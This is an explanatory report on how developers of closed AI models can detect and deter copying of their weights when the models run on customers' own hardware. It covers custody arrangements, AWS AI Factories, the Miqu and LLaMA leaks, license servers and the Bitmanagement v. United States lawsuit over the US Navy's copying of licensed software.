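# License Enforcement, Telemetry and Copy Protection for Closed AI Models on Customers' Own Hardware

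## Closed models on customers' hardware and what the developer can see

A closed AI model is one whose developer does not publish its weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model, so a developer that depends on selling access has good reason to guard them. Most customers never receive the weights and instead send their questions over the internet to servers that the developer or a cloud company runs.

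Some customers cannot use models in the cloud, and a few developers now let them run closed models on-premises, meaning on hardware in the customer's own facility, whoever operates it. The developer then loses the view it has in the cloud, where every request and every attempt to read the files passes through machines that it or its partner controls. It knows only what it has arranged to find out. It can require the software to get permission from a license server or to report back, encrypt the weights, tie the decryption key to particular hardware, hide a different mark in each customer's copy, send auditors, or go to court. Most of these methods are older than modern AI, and each would reveal some kinds of copying and miss others.

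### Weights are files

The size of a model's weights in bytes is the number of parameters (individual weights) times the bits used for each, divided by eight. A model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes 140 GB. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, with some loss of accuracy, and at 4 bits the same model takes about 35 GB. A network link of 10 gigabits per second carries 1.25 GB per second at best, so it can transfer the 4-bit version in 28 seconds and the 16-bit version in just under two minutes. Developers of the leading closed models mostly don't disclose their parameter counts, but a model with a trillion parameters at 4 bits would take 500 GB, which would still fit on a portable drive and could cross the same link in just under seven minutes.

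Quantization also makes a stolen model easier to use. The 35 GB version fits in the memory of one 80 GB data-center GPU, while the 140 GB version needs at least two. A quantized copy is also no longer identical to the original file, so a developer that searches the internet for its exact file will not find the copy.

Copying a model's weight file leaves the original in place, and the model keeps working as before. Reading the file does not stand out much either, because the serving software reads all of it at every start to load the weights into GPU memory, and backups and disk snapshots read it too. An operating system can log who opened the file, and a firewall can log how much data went out, but on-premises those logs usually belong to the customer, whose administrators can switch them off or edit them.

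RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide to security controls for AI systems, describes weights as the core intellectual property of the systems that use them and warns that theft allows replication of the model and targeted attacks. It recommends conventional measures: encrypting the weights in storage and in transit, restricting access to authorized staff, and keeping the weights on secure servers and off local devices. This is sound advice for whoever runs the servers, but when a model is deployed on-premises, that is often not the party with the most to lose from a theft.

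### Why customers want them in the building

The demand comes from organizations with rules about where their data may go. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic bring Claude on-premises via AI Factories* (2026) lists public bodies, highly regulated industries and companies in countries with strict data sovereignty laws. Forlex, a Brazilian firm that builds software for lawyers, says its customers have professional duties of confidentiality, and many need client data to stay in their own data centers. Wheatley's *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (2026) reports that the Turkish bank Akbank has to follow local rules on data location.

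Customers' own policies are often stricter than the law. British data protection law, for instance, allows personal data to be sent abroad if there is a lawful basis and safeguards are in place. KBY Technologies' *Claude On Premises* points out that many UK public bodies and regulated firms nevertheless choose to keep their most sensitive data on their own premises. Trust also matters, because a customer has to take a cloud provider's promise to store nothing on faith but can control access to a machine on its own site.

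Developers have a commercial reason to agree to on-premises installation, because a company that wants a model on its own hardware can download one with open weights instead. Сизов (2026), in the Ukrainian news report *AWS вперше робить Anthropic Claude доступним локально*, writes that on-premises installation puts Anthropic's model into large regulated data centers that a closed model could not otherwise have entered.

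### Who holds the weights, and how

"On-premises" covers arrangements that differ a great deal in how easily someone at the customer's site could copy the model.

The loosest arrangement is to hand over plain files under a contract. Mistral, the French developer, gave an early model to selected customers, and in 2024 an employee of one of them leaked it publicly. The leaked model became known as Miqu. Later that year, Mistral posted the weights of Mistral Large 2 for anyone to download for research. Its terms require businesses that want to host the model themselves to buy a commercial license, but no technical control enforces this.

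A developer can instead ship a packaged server, which bundles the model, the software that runs it and often a license check so that the customer can start them together. Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells mainly to businesses, offers private deployments in this form, on the customer's machines or in the customer's cloud account. Packaging makes the product easier to install and gives the developer a place to put its checks. It does little to hide the weights from an administrator, because the package has to unpack on the customer's machine, where an administrator with full rights can normally look inside.

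Encrypting the weights on machines that the customer runs is a stricter arrangement. The files on disk are useless without a key, so protection depends on where the key goes when the model runs. In April 2025, Google announced that its Gemini models would run on Google Distributed Cloud, its line of cloud hardware for customers' own sites, using Nvidia chips with confidential computing, which keeps memory encrypted and inaccessible to the machine's administrator. Google also sells an air-gapped version, which has no connection to outside networks and therefore cannot send automatic reports to Google.

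OpenAI's installation at Los Alamos National Laboratory shows how much the customer's own security can matter. In January 2025 OpenAI announced an agreement to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at the laboratory, for researchers there and at two other US nuclear weapons laboratories. Los Alamos operates the machine. It has guarded secrets for eighty years, a guarantee that a bank or law firm can't match, and this presumably reassured OpenAI more than any license check could have.

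Finally, the vendor can install its own system in the customer's building and continue to run and control it.

### Claude in AWS AI Factories

The most prominent vendor-operated offer is Anthropic's Claude models on AI Factories, which are racks of AI chips, storage and networking that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, installs in a customer's data center. AWS launched AI Factories in December 2025 (AWS, 2025) and added Claude, which had not previously been available on-premises, on December 2, 2026.

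The customer provides space, power and cooling. AWS supplies the hardware, either its own Trainium chips or Nvidia GPUs, and runs it for that customer alone or for a group the customer approves, such as the agencies of one government. AWS states in its FAQ that only its own personnel may operate the infrastructure. The customer's staff use Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's service for calling AI models, with the same programming interface as in the cloud. They can send the model text and get text back, which doesn't require access to the weight files.

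Accounts differ on who is already using it. Wheatley describes Akbank as running Claude this way for customer support and risk management. Amazon says only that Akbank, Forlex and the Brazilian energy company Petrobras are among the organizations "looking to" bring Claude on-premises. Amazon's wording is the safer guide, because AWS estimates that installation takes three to six months once the data center is ready.

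The security case depends on Nitro v7, the newest generation of the hardware and firmware AWS uses to isolate customers' workloads. Amazon says Nitro v7 provides "Zero Operator Access" for both kinds of chip. Before the offer included Claude, AWS had explained this idea for the Nitro system generally, saying that its staff and systems have no mechanism for logging in to the host machines, reading the memory of a running workload, or reading customer data on encrypted disks.

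All of this concerns the customer's data, which AWS and Anthropic promise not to see. The weights pose the opposite problem, since they are Anthropic's secret but sit in the customer's building. The same design may well protect them too. If the host machines accept no logins from the people who operate them, they probably accept none from the customer, who has no operating role. AWS also says on its product page that "no one, including AWS" can reach the workloads. Сизов reports that, according to Amazon, Nitro v7 was one reason Anthropic allowed Claude onto customers' premises at all. Isolation that protected only customers' prompts seems unlikely to have persuaded Anthropic, so it is fair to infer that Nitro v7 also shields the weights, though this is still only an inference.

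Amazon also states that AWS meets Anthropic's security requirements, but does not list them. In its FAQ, AWS covers encryption of the customer's data in some detail but does not explain how a closed model's weights are stored on disk, who holds the keys to them, or what would happen if someone removed a drive from a rack. In *Claude on-premises*, an article for a German trade site, Cornelißen (2026) reviewed the launch material and found no statement about who owns the weights or whether a customer could take them elsewhere, and no independent test of Zero Operator Access.

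The network link matters as much as the isolation for detecting copies. An AI Factory connects to a parent AWS Region, one of the company's ordinary cloud locations, and customers manage it through that Region's console, so it is not air-gapped. Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) explains that prompts and answers stay on site while the management functions remain tied to the public cloud. Cornelißen found no description of fully disconnected operation from either company. AWS therefore has a standing connection that could carry signs of tampering. KBY Technologies advises customers to ask AWS in writing which logs, metrics or telemetry leave the premises, because the launch material does not list them. The advice concerns customers' privacy, but the answer would also show how much Anthropic could learn about an attempt to copy its weights.

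OpenAI's models are to follow the same route. Business Quarter reported on December 3 that both companies' models were "becoming available" in AI Factories, with availability varying by country. AWS confirms the plan on its product page, which offers Claude and OpenAI models through Bedrock. AWS, the seller, says inference runs "entirely within your own data center". OpenAI had by then been on Bedrock for less than six months, according to its statement on the partnership (OpenAI, 2026).

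### Copied, run, published

A developer that worries about a "leak" may have any of three events in mind, and they leave different traces.

The first is copying the model, which takes seconds or minutes. Any traces are on the customer's disks and network, such as a log entry, a burst of outgoing traffic, or a drive that someone plugged in. These traces don't help the developer if nobody is watching for them, or if the person watching made the copy.

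The next step, if there is one, is to run the copy in private. Whoever runs it needs GPUs and electricity but not the developer's software, because free programs can serve most common model designs and a capable engineer can adapt one for the rest. Running the copy with other software also avoids any license check or reporting function in the original package. An offline copy can keep working for years, and the developer receives no information about it whether it is stored or in use.

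Unlike a copy kept private, a published copy has to appear where other people can find it, but the developer must still recognize it. The uploader may have quantized the model, trained it further or renamed it, so someone has to notice that its answers are suspiciously similar to the product's. A copy can also be partly public, when an operator offers it through a paid service and passes it off as their own model.

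Who did the copying affects all of this. Four kinds of people are worth keeping apart.

A careless employee has legitimate access to the model files and doesn't plan to leak them. They might copy the files to a laptop to test something at home, or share them with a friend who posts them. They seldom hide what they did, so even simple checks may catch them, and their copies are the most likely to become public by accident.

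A cheating customer wants more use than it paid for, such as a second installation in another office, and has no wish to publish the model. It controls the building, the machines, the logs and often the system clock, and it can spend months working out what the software reports and how to stop the reporting. Its contract, bank account and reputation give auditors and courts some leverage over it.

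A criminal intruder has less time and less control than the customer, and wants money. The intruder may sell the model quietly or demand a ransom, in which case the developer at least learns what happened. If the victim refuses to pay, the intruder may publish the model.

A state intruder can take its time, use specialists and, if necessary, recruit an insider. It wants the model for its own laboratories or agencies. Publishing the weights would give them to its rivals and warn the victim, so a competent state service would copy them, run them on closed networks and keep the theft secret.

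Which of the four can attack the model depends on the custody arrangement. All of them can get at a model delivered as plain files. A vendor-operated installation removes most of the cheating customer's tools, but not its physical access to the room, and it adds the vendor's own technicians to the list of insiders. KBY Technologies notes that AWS and customer staff share a physical space in an AI Factory, so rules on escorts and out-of-hours work start to matter.

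### What silence is worth

In nearly every case the developer hears nothing. No alarm goes off, no customer confesses, no file appears online. That silence is evidence that nobody has copied the weights only so far as a copy would have broken it. Write $C$ for "someone has made a copy" and $S$ for "the developer has heard nothing". Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives:

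$$P(C \mid S) = \frac{P(S \mid C)\,P(C)}{P(S \mid C)\,P(C) + P(S \mid \text{no } C)\,P(\text{no } C)}$$

How much a developer can learn from silence depends mainly on $P(S \mid C)$, the chance of silence even though a copy exists. Suppose a developer starts with a 5% suspicion that someone at a given site has copied its model, and false alarms never happen. If its checks would catch nine copies in ten, silence lowers the suspicion to about 0.5%. If they would catch half, it falls to 2.6%. If they would catch none, it stays at 5%, no matter how long the silence lasts. A developer who relies on automatic reports from an air-gapped site is roughly in that last position, because no reports would arrive whether or not a copy existed.

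False alarms also weaken the evidence from a check that stays silent. If a check detects nine in ten copies and never raises a false alarm, its silence cuts the odds of a copy by a factor of ten. If it also raises an alarm at half of the sites that made no copy, because of a failed disk or a lapsed connection, its silence cuts the odds by only a factor of five.

The chance of detection also depends on who the copier is, and an average over all of them can mislead. Take the same 5% suspicion and split it, with invented numbers, between a careless employee whom the checks would probably catch and a state intruder whom they would almost certainly miss:

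| Who made a copy | Suspicion before | Chance that the checks catch it | Suspicion after silence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careless employee | 4% | 90% | 0.4% |
| State intruder | 1% | 2% | 1.0% |
| Either | 5% | | 1.4% |

Total suspicion has dropped by more than two thirds, which is partly good news. But suspicion of a state intruder has not changed, so its share of the total has risen from a fifth to about 70%. More silence of the same kind would hardly reduce the suspicion of a state intruder.

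The three events also need separate calculations. If someone published the weights of a well-known model under its own name, strangers would probably notice within days, so a month without reports is strong evidence that nobody has done so. It is much weaker evidence that nobody is running a copy in private, and it has almost no bearing on whether someone is storing an unused copy that they could still publish next year.

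## The 2024 Miqu leak and other leaks of distributed weights

Miqu is the clearest public case of a closed model leaking from a customer. Within a few days, internet users suspected where it came from, and Mistral confirmed it on January 31, 2024.

According to VentureBeat, a user with the handle Miqu Dev posted a set of files named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, on or about January 28. But Second State, a software company that blogged about the model on the day of Mistral's confirmation, put the upload six days before its post, around January 25. The files can't have been posted later than the 28th, because AI News' *RWKV "Eagle" v5* (2024), a digest of AI chat on Discord servers for January 27 and 28, describes users testing the model and arguing about its origin.

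On the day of the upload, an anonymous user, possibly the uploader, posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. The uploader explained very little. On the model's Hugging Face page, *miqu 70b*, they called it the "first model in the potential series", listed a few settings and said it used Mistral's prompt format.

### The clues

A prompt format is the set of markers that a chat model expects around the user's message. A model usually answers worse with the wrong markers, so anyone who shares a model has a practical reason to give its format. Miqu's format was only weak evidence that the model came from Mistral. Anyone who had trained a model on top of Mistral's open models might have kept the format, and the chat version of Meta's Llama 2, which anyone can download, uses nearly the same markers.

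The name was another hint. Maxime Labonne, a machine learning scientist at JP Morgan, wondered on LinkedIn whether "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized".

The test scores attracted the most attention. Mistral Medium, the company's strongest model at the time, ran only on servers that Mistral controlled, so outsiders could compare its behavior with Miqu's but not its weights. In a post of January 30 that TechBriefly (2024) reproduced, a user reported a score of 83.5 for Miqu on EQ-Bench, a test of how well a model judges emotions in dialogue. That was above Mistral Medium's score. In figures that Second State collected, Miqu scored just below Mistral Medium on MT-Bench, which grades answers in short conversations. Some users also thought the two models' answers read alike.

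Close but unequal scores fit several explanations. Some people on Discord thought Miqu was a leaked Mistral Medium, and others thought it was a Llama 2 model that someone had trained further. It could also have been a distillation, a new model trained to imitate Mistral Medium's answers. A good distillation would write like the original and score close to it, so benchmark results alone couldn't rule this out. Another theory was that Mistral itself had leaked the model. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* notes that the company had first released its Mixtral model through a torrent, a link for peer-to-peer file sharing. AI News fairly summed up the weekend's debate as "not proven either way". Users had good reason to suspect a connection with Mistral, but it took someone with inside knowledge to say what it was.

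### Mistral's reply

On January 31 Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, wrote on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a quantized and watermarked version of an old model. Mistral had made the model by retraining Llama 2 so that it could start working quickly with a few selected customers. People who had guessed Llama 2 and people who had guessed Mistral were both partly right. A later AI News headline described Miqu as a confirmed early version of Mistral Medium, but Mensch's post does not mention Mistral Medium.

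Mensch added that the main training had finished on the day Mistral released Mistral 7B, its first public model. That was September 27, 2023, four months before the upload. The employee could have copied the files at any time after the customer received them, so the unauthorized copy may have existed for anywhere from a few hours to most of those four months.

Mensch's account also opened a discussion titled "Might consider attribution" on the Hugging Face page with the leaked files. He did not ask for the files to come down, and The Decoder reported that Mistral appeared to have no plans to remove them.

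One user did ask for the model's removal, in a thread titled *Ethical issue(s)*, arguing that leaving it up would discourage companies from contributing to the site. Others replied that they would upload it again or share it by torrent if Hugging Face deleted it. By then, removing the original page would have achieved little, because someone had already converted the quantized files back into a full-size format. This conversion can't restore the accuracy lost in quantization, but it makes further training easier. Hobbyists then built new models from the result. One of these, miqu-1-103b, is a larger model made by interleaving Miqu's layers with copies of themselves, and its Hugging Face page credits the leaked model.

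The uploader does not seem to have felt much pressure. They were still joking with visitors on February 4, in desuAnon's thread *desu*, and distantquant (2024) could still start a new discussion on the page on February 26.

Mistral had reasons to be relaxed about the leak. The model was old, Mensch said the company had made good progress since, and reporters took the leak as a sign that Mistral might soon match GPT-4, then the leading model. Its response is a poor guide to what other developers would do, because a developer that found its current flagship on Hugging Face would probably react very differently.

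### What Mistral has not said

Mensch's post appears to be Mistral's only account of the leak, and it leaves out most of what another developer would want to know.

Mistral has not said when it learned of the leak. Its staff may have recognized the files within hours of the upload, or they may have heard about them from public discussion online. No public evidence suggests that they knew of the copy before it appeared on Hugging Face.

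Mistral has also not said whether the watermark identified the customer. A developer can hide a different mark in each customer's weights, which may be how Mensch could attribute the leak to a customer's employee within days. But Mistral may have put the same mark in every copy, which would show only that the model was Mistral's. It could also have found the source by asking each of its few selected customers, or the employee could have admitted it.

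A watermark unique to a customer normally identifies only the customer, because everyone at that company uses the same files. But Mensch attributed the leak to an employee and even described the person's state of mind. Unless he was guessing, he probably had information from the customer or the leaker, in addition to anything he learned from the watermark.

Mistral has never publicly named the customer or the employee, and no lawsuit, canceled contract or dismissal seems to have become public, though any of these could have happened quietly. The case is therefore weak evidence about deterrence. An employee of another customer who followed the news in 2024 would have seen that the leaker went unnamed and that Mistral responded with a joke.

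### LLaMA and later cases

Meta's first LLaMA model had leaked a year earlier. Meta did not sell the model, but researchers had to apply for access to the weights. The Verge Today reported that a torrent of the model appeared on 4chan on March 3, 2023, one week after Meta began taking requests. The person who posted it had presumably received the files from Meta or from someone who had, and Meta appears never to have said who it was. People shared the model as LLaMA, so nobody had to work out what it was. Meta asked Hugging Face and GitHub to remove copies, but the model had already spread.

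LLaMA went to a much wider group than Miqu did. PromptRiskDB's *Model weight leak*, an entry in a catalogue of AI risks, points out that as more people gain access, a leak becomes more likely and its source harder to identify. A company with a few early customers can question all of them, but questioning a long list of approved researchers is hardly practical.

Two later leaks involved models that were about to become public. In July 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B appeared on Hugging Face and 4chan the day before its official release. NewBeeNLP's *What the Leaked Llama 3.1 405B Reveals About Meta's Newest LLM* suggests that the owner of a Hugging Face repository failed to make it private in time, but does not establish who the owner was. It puts the files at about 764 GB, while GenAI360's *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked* puts them at almost 820 GB. These are probably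 the same size in binary and decimal gigabytes. A model with 405 billion parameters at 16 bits each would take 810 GB, so the leak was very likely the full model.

Something similar happened to OpenAI in early August 2025, when users noticed its 120-billion-parameter model on Hugging Face. Commenters in a Hacker News discussion, preserved on the mirror site frontpage, suspected incompetence, a deliberate tease, or a tip from someone bound by a confidentiality agreement. Nobody established who had uploaded the model. OpenAI officially released it within days, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Neither company lost a secret it meant to keep, but both cases show how closely people watch Hugging Face for new models.

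In the Miqu leak, a customer's copy of a closed model became public. No leak from 2025 or 2026 seems to match this, though two incidents from 2026 come close in different ways.

In April, Fortune (2026) covered a report that an unauthorized group had been using Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to about 40 companies for security work. As far as is publicly known, the group did not have the model's weights. It had reportedly used the model continuously since its release and could still do so when the story appeared. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems. That statement leaves open whether Anthropic had noticed anything before journalists did. David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people at those companies probably had access and that a leak was almost inevitable.

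The other incident was a theft from Mistral. OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026) reports that a group called TeamPCP stole 450 repositories of source code and training data and threatened to publish them if nobody bought them. The entry, an AI-generated summary, does not mention weights. Mistral confirmed a breach, which it linked to a contaminated software development kit, and said that its core systems and user data were unaffected. The thieves revealed the theft themselves because they wanted money for the material, so the public might never have heard of it if a buyer had approached them privately first.

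### Copies that nobody published

The LLaMA and Miqu leaks became known because someone posted the weights online. No license check, access log or audit is known to have helped reveal either leak. The two cases are decent evidence that people will quickly notice a capable model once it appears on a popular site, but not of how often customers' staff or intruders copy weights and keep them without posting them.

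A rough calculation shows how little a single case like Miqu can settle. Suppose people have made $N$ unauthorized copies of closed models at customers' sites, and that each copy has an independent chance $p$ of ending up in public where someone recognizes it. The probability of exactly one known leak is

$$P(\text{one known leak}) = N\,p\,(1-p)^{N-1}$$

With two copies and a 50% chance that each becomes public, the chance that exactly one does is 50%. With a hundred copies and a 1% chance for each, it is 37%. These numbers are invented, but they show that one known leak can fit almost equally well with one hidden copy or 99. A developer would need an independent estimate of $p$, the chance that a given copy becomes public, to tell these cases apart. Published leaks can't provide that estimate because they don't include the copies that stayed private.

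The same selection means that careless or enthusiastic employees are likely to be overrepresented among known leakers, because cheating customers and state intruders have reasons to keep their copies private. A developer that designed its defenses around the known leakers would therefore prepare for the people who are easiest to catch.

The week in the LLaMA case ran from the first access requests to publication, and the few days in the Miqu case ran from publication to confirmation. Neither figure measures the time between copying and discovery, which a developer would most like to know. That period has no end date if the copy stays private.

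Even some leaked models that were published may not have been recognized as leaks. Miqu's uploader gave it a name that hinted at its origin and stated that it used Mistral's prompt format. Without those clues, and with a little further training to disguise its style, the model might have passed for another variant of Llama 2.

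## License keys and license servers

Anyone who downloaded Miqu could run it, because nothing in the files required Mistral's permission. Makers of expensive engineering and graphics programs have long built license checks into their products, and a developer that ships a packaged model can do the same.

### How the check works

The simplest form is a license file, a short text the vendor writes for each customer. It typically lists the product, the machine that may run it, the number of users and an expiry date. A customer could edit the text, so the vendor adds a digital signature, a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute but anyone can check.

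In the RSA signature scheme, for example, the vendor builds two numbers, $n$ and $e$, into the program and keeps a third, $d$, secret. It runs the license text through a hash function, which turns text of any length into a number $h$, and computes the signature

$$s = h^{d} \bmod n$$

At start-up the program computes $h$ again from the license text in front of it and tests whether

$$s^{e} \bmod n = h$$

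(Real systems also pad $h$ in a fixed way before signing.) If the customer changes "20 users" to "200 users", $h$ changes and the test fails. The customer can't compute a valid new signature without $d$.

The program then compares the machine named in the file with the one it is running on, using the computer's name, the address of its network card or a disk serial number. On a virtual machine, an administrator can usually set all of these to any value. The expiry check depends on the system clock, which the customer also controls. A program can save the latest date it has read from the clock and refuse to start if the clock has gone backward, but an administrator who sets the clock back can also restore an older backup of the saved date.

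None of these tricks involves forging the signature, and neither does the more direct method of editing the program. The license check ends in a yes or a no, so someone who can edit the code can make the answer always yes. Vendors hide the check and repeat it in many places, which slows the edit but doesn't prevent it.

A license server is a program on the customer's network that limits how many copies of a product can be open at once, instead of licensing each machine separately. Each copy requests a session from the server when it opens and returns it when it closes. Under this arrangement, called a floating or concurrent license, a customer with 20 licenses can install the product on 500 computers but have only 20 sessions open at a time. A copy that crashes doesn't return its session, so servers commonly require a regular signal from each open session and free its place when the signals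 stop. The customer could double the limit by starting a second server. To prevent this, the server has its own signed license file that identifies the machine it runs on, although cloning a virtual machine can get around this check.

The customer runs this server, so the vendor sees its records only if the customer sends them. With online renewal, the vendor grants permission for a limited period, say 30 days, and the program has to contact the vendor's own server before the period ends. A shorter period cuts off a copied installation sooner, but it does the same to a paying customer whose connection fails.

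Renewal can also expose a clone. If the vendor's server issues a new random token each time and accepts only the latest one, the original and the clone start out with the same token, and whichever renews second presents an outdated token. This works only if the clone connects to the server, and a careful thief would keep it offline.

### Activation without a connection

An air-gapped site can't renew online, so vendors offer offline activation. The program displays a request code that contains the machine's identity and a random number. An employee takes the code to a connected computer, sends it to the vendor, and brings back the vendor's signed response. The program checks the signature, and the random number stops anyone from reusing an old response.

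The vendor now knows the identity of the machine that requested activation and the date of the request, but it may learn nothing more until the license expires. It can't revoke the license early or detect a clone, because neither the original machine nor the clone ever connects. When a customer wants to move a license to new hardware, the vendor can ask for a code showing that the old installation was deactivated, but an administrator who took a snapshot beforehand can restore that installation.

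Short expiry dates restore some contact between vendor and customer, since somebody has to repeat the procedure every few months. From each request, the vendor learns that the licensed installation still exists and that the customer still wants it, but learns nothing about any other installation.

### Why weights are harder to license

In an ordinary program, the license check and the useful functions are part of the same code. Someone who wants a drawing program without its license check has to find and remove the check, then do so again for the next version.

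A model's weights are data and can't run a license check, so the check has to be in the serving software. Someone who copies the weights can avoid it by running them with other software. The vendor can make this harder by using an unusual file format or an unpublished model design, but the serving software has to handle both, and an engineer can study how it does so. If the weights are encrypted, the person copying them also needs a decryption key.

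GitLab's offline installation guide shows how a vendor can license its software without controlling the model weights used with it. GitLab, which makes a platform for managing software projects, sells AI features called GitLab Duo that customers can run on their own machines with models of their choice. At a site without an internet connection, the administrator has to transfer three items separately: GitLab's gateway software, the model weights, and vLLM, a free program for serving models. GitLab requires an offline license for this setup, but vLLM can serve the same weights without GitLab.

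### Keys in current model products

GitLab's license controls access to GitLab's features. To use Duo, customers must activate their installation with a code, and GitLab allows an offline license only with the self-hosted version. While designing that version, a GitLab developer pointed out that an air-gapped installation could not connect to GitLab's cloud service to check whether a user had the right subscription. In the architecture GitLab later documented, the customer's installation issues access tokens and a gateway on the customer's network verifies them. This keeps out users without a valid token, but both steps run on the customer's machines.

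The same limit affects billing. According to GitLab's *Self-hosted models*, customers with an offline license pay under an enterprise agreement and need a separate add-on. Since version 18.9, GitLab has charged online customers for Duo's agent features by usage, which requires GitLab to measure that usage.

NVIDIA's NIM products are packaged servers for its own GPUs. NVIDIA offers them for self-hosting under its AI Enterprise license, according to its *Getting Started*. The customer generates a key. NVIDIA's *Downloadable NIM QSG* says this key authenticates the customer to download a NIM and run it on their own infrastructure.

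NVIDIA's key controls who can download the model more than who can run it later. In NVIDIA's *Air-Gap Deployment*, the customer first runs the product with a network connection to fill a local cache, then starts it from the cache with no outbound network access. NVIDIA tells customers not to set the key in the second phase, and the start command lists the GPUs, the model and the cache folder, but no license file. An older NVIDIA guide also allows customers to move a downloaded cache to an air-gapped system. This is reasonable for the model in NVIDIA's quick-start example, a version of Llama 3 whose weights Meta already distributes, but it would be weak protection for a closed model.

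### Bitmanagement and the US Navy

Vendors and customers seldom publish accounts of how a license server worked in practice. The lawsuit *Bitmanagement v. United States* forced both sides to disclose this for an ordinary graphics program.

Bitmanagement, a small German company, made BS Contact Geo, a program that displays geographic scenes in 3D. The US Navy wanted it for SPIDERS 3D, a web application for viewing its bases and facilities, and bought one license for $990 in 2006. Users normally had to get a key from Bitmanagement specific to each computer. The Navy could not approve a program with such keys for its secure intranet, so Bitmanagement supplied two keys that worked on any machine, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit in *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States* (2021). In 2007 the company added a silent installer that let administrators install the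 program remotely on many computers. The Navy bought 100 more licenses in 2008 for $30,000.

By 2011 the Navy still had 20 of those licenses unused. Licensing by the machine caused trouble whenever a hard drive failed or one person used several computers, and the Navy asked for something more flexible. The U.S. Court of Federal Claims' *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. USA* (2019) sets out the three tracking options that Peter Schickel, Bitmanagement's chief executive, offered in reply:

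- The program would have no limit, and someone would list the computers or users in a Word document or a table.
- Each copy would check at start-up how many others were running in the same part of the network, and would notify the user if there were too many.
- A server running around the clock would keep a count, and a copy that asked for a session beyond the limit would notify the user.

The Navy chose the server and proposed Flexera, a license manager it already used for the design program AutoCAD and expected to work without changes to BS Contact Geo. Schickel agreed: "Let's go for the floating license server approach." In 2012 the Navy bought 18 more licenses for $5,490, bringing its total to 119. The 18 new licenses and the 20 unused ones were to float under Flexera, so the server should have allowed 38 people to use the program at once.

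In an early test in July 2012, the Navy found that it could use only one license at a time and that Flexera did not work with the installation file. Bitmanagement sent a new file within three weeks. A year later the Navy began installing the program on the unclassified Windows 7 computers of its main intranet, and it eventually made 429,604 copies there.

Each copy had two parts, a desktop program and a web browser plug-in. Flexera tracked only the desktop program. According to Bitmanagement's *Plaintiff’s Memorandum in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment on Liability* (2018), SPIDERS 3D relied on the plug-in, so the server was counting sessions of the part that Navy staff had less reason to open. In 2015 the Navy stopped using Flexera to track the desktop program. The U.S. Court of Federal Claims found in *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. USA* (2022) that the Navy had no access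 records for the plug-in for any of the three years, and no records for the desktop program for one of those years.

### How the vendor learned of the copies

Bitmanagement learned of the copies from emails. In October 2011 a contractor told the company that the Navy planned to roll the program out across its whole network. Between August 2012 and July 2013 the Navy wrote to Bitmanagement at least five times about its deployment plans, which covered more than 350,000 computers, and Bitmanagement sent friendly replies. The U.S. Court of Federal Claims noted that the company advertised the rollout to another potential customer in July 2013.

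TorrentFreak's *U.S. Navy Returns Fire in $600m Piracy Lawsuit* quotes the government's statement that one progress email, sent in the summer or fall of 2013, reported successful deployment to 104,922 computers. In October 2013, David Colleen, the reseller who handled the sales, told the Navy that Bitmanagement had seen the figure of over 100,000 and expected a large check. Bitmanagement said in its later brief that the mass installation had surprised it but that it had been confident it would be paid.

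Bitmanagement knew about the copies within months, probably sooner, because the Navy told it, but it lacked a reliable count of their use. In February 2014 the Navy sent it three Flexera reports for the previous five months, which covered only the desktop program and not the plug-in. A reader who didn't know the plug-in was missing could easily have taken them for a complete record. The courts' findings give no date for when Bitmanagement realized this.

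The Navy ordered 88 more licenses in September 2015, but the order was never filled. Bitmanagement's lawyers wrote to the Navy in June 2016, and the company sued the next month for about $596 million. The Navy removed the program from all its computers that September and then reinstalled it on 34.

### The rulings and the damages

In 2019 the U.S. Court of Federal Claims ruled for the Navy. Bitmanagement had never signed a contract with the Navy directly, but the judge concluded from the company's emails and its help with the installer that it had authorized the copying. The court reasoned that the number of installed copies hardly mattered, because the license server, Flexera, would let only 38 people use the program at once. The court did not examine whether Flexera had actually enforced that limit.

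In February 2021, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit reversed the result. It accepted that the Navy had an implied license, meaning permission that a court infers from the parties' conduct, to install the program widely. But it held that tracking by Flexera was a condition of that license, because it saw no other feasible reason for a vendor to allow unlimited free copies of a commercial product. It also held that monitoring half of each copy did not meet the condition. A customer who breaks an ordinary promise in a license normally faces a claim for breach of contract, while one who fails to meet a condition has no permission to copy and infringes the copyright.

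The government objected that Bitmanagement had failed to deliver software that Flexera could track properly. The court answered that only the Navy could have checked whether tracking worked before it made the copies, and that if tracking was impossible, the Navy could not lawfully have made them at all. Judge Pauline Newman agreed that the Navy had infringed but found no license for the mass copying.

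Bitmanagement then asked for $155.4 million, or $259 for each of an estimated 600,000 copies. The appeals court had told the trial court to base damages on actual use, however, and the missing records made that hard to measure. Web logs from SPIDERS 3D showed 224 users in one year and 187 in the next. For the first year, which had no logs, the trial court assumed 224 again, because the Navy had expected demand to be high. That gave 635 users, or 597 after subtracting the 38 licenses. The court added 100 simultaneous-use licenses that it thought the Navy would have agreed to buy in 2013:

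| What the Navy would have bought | Number | Price each | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Licenses for individual users | 597 | $200 | $119,400 |
| Simultaneous-use licenses | 100 | $350 | $35,000 |
| Damages | | | $154,400 |

The award, which excluded compensation for delayed payment, comes to about 36 cents per infringing copy. The U.S. Court of Federal Claims said the evidence could have supported $10 per copy, or nearly $4.3 million, if its instructions had allowed that method.

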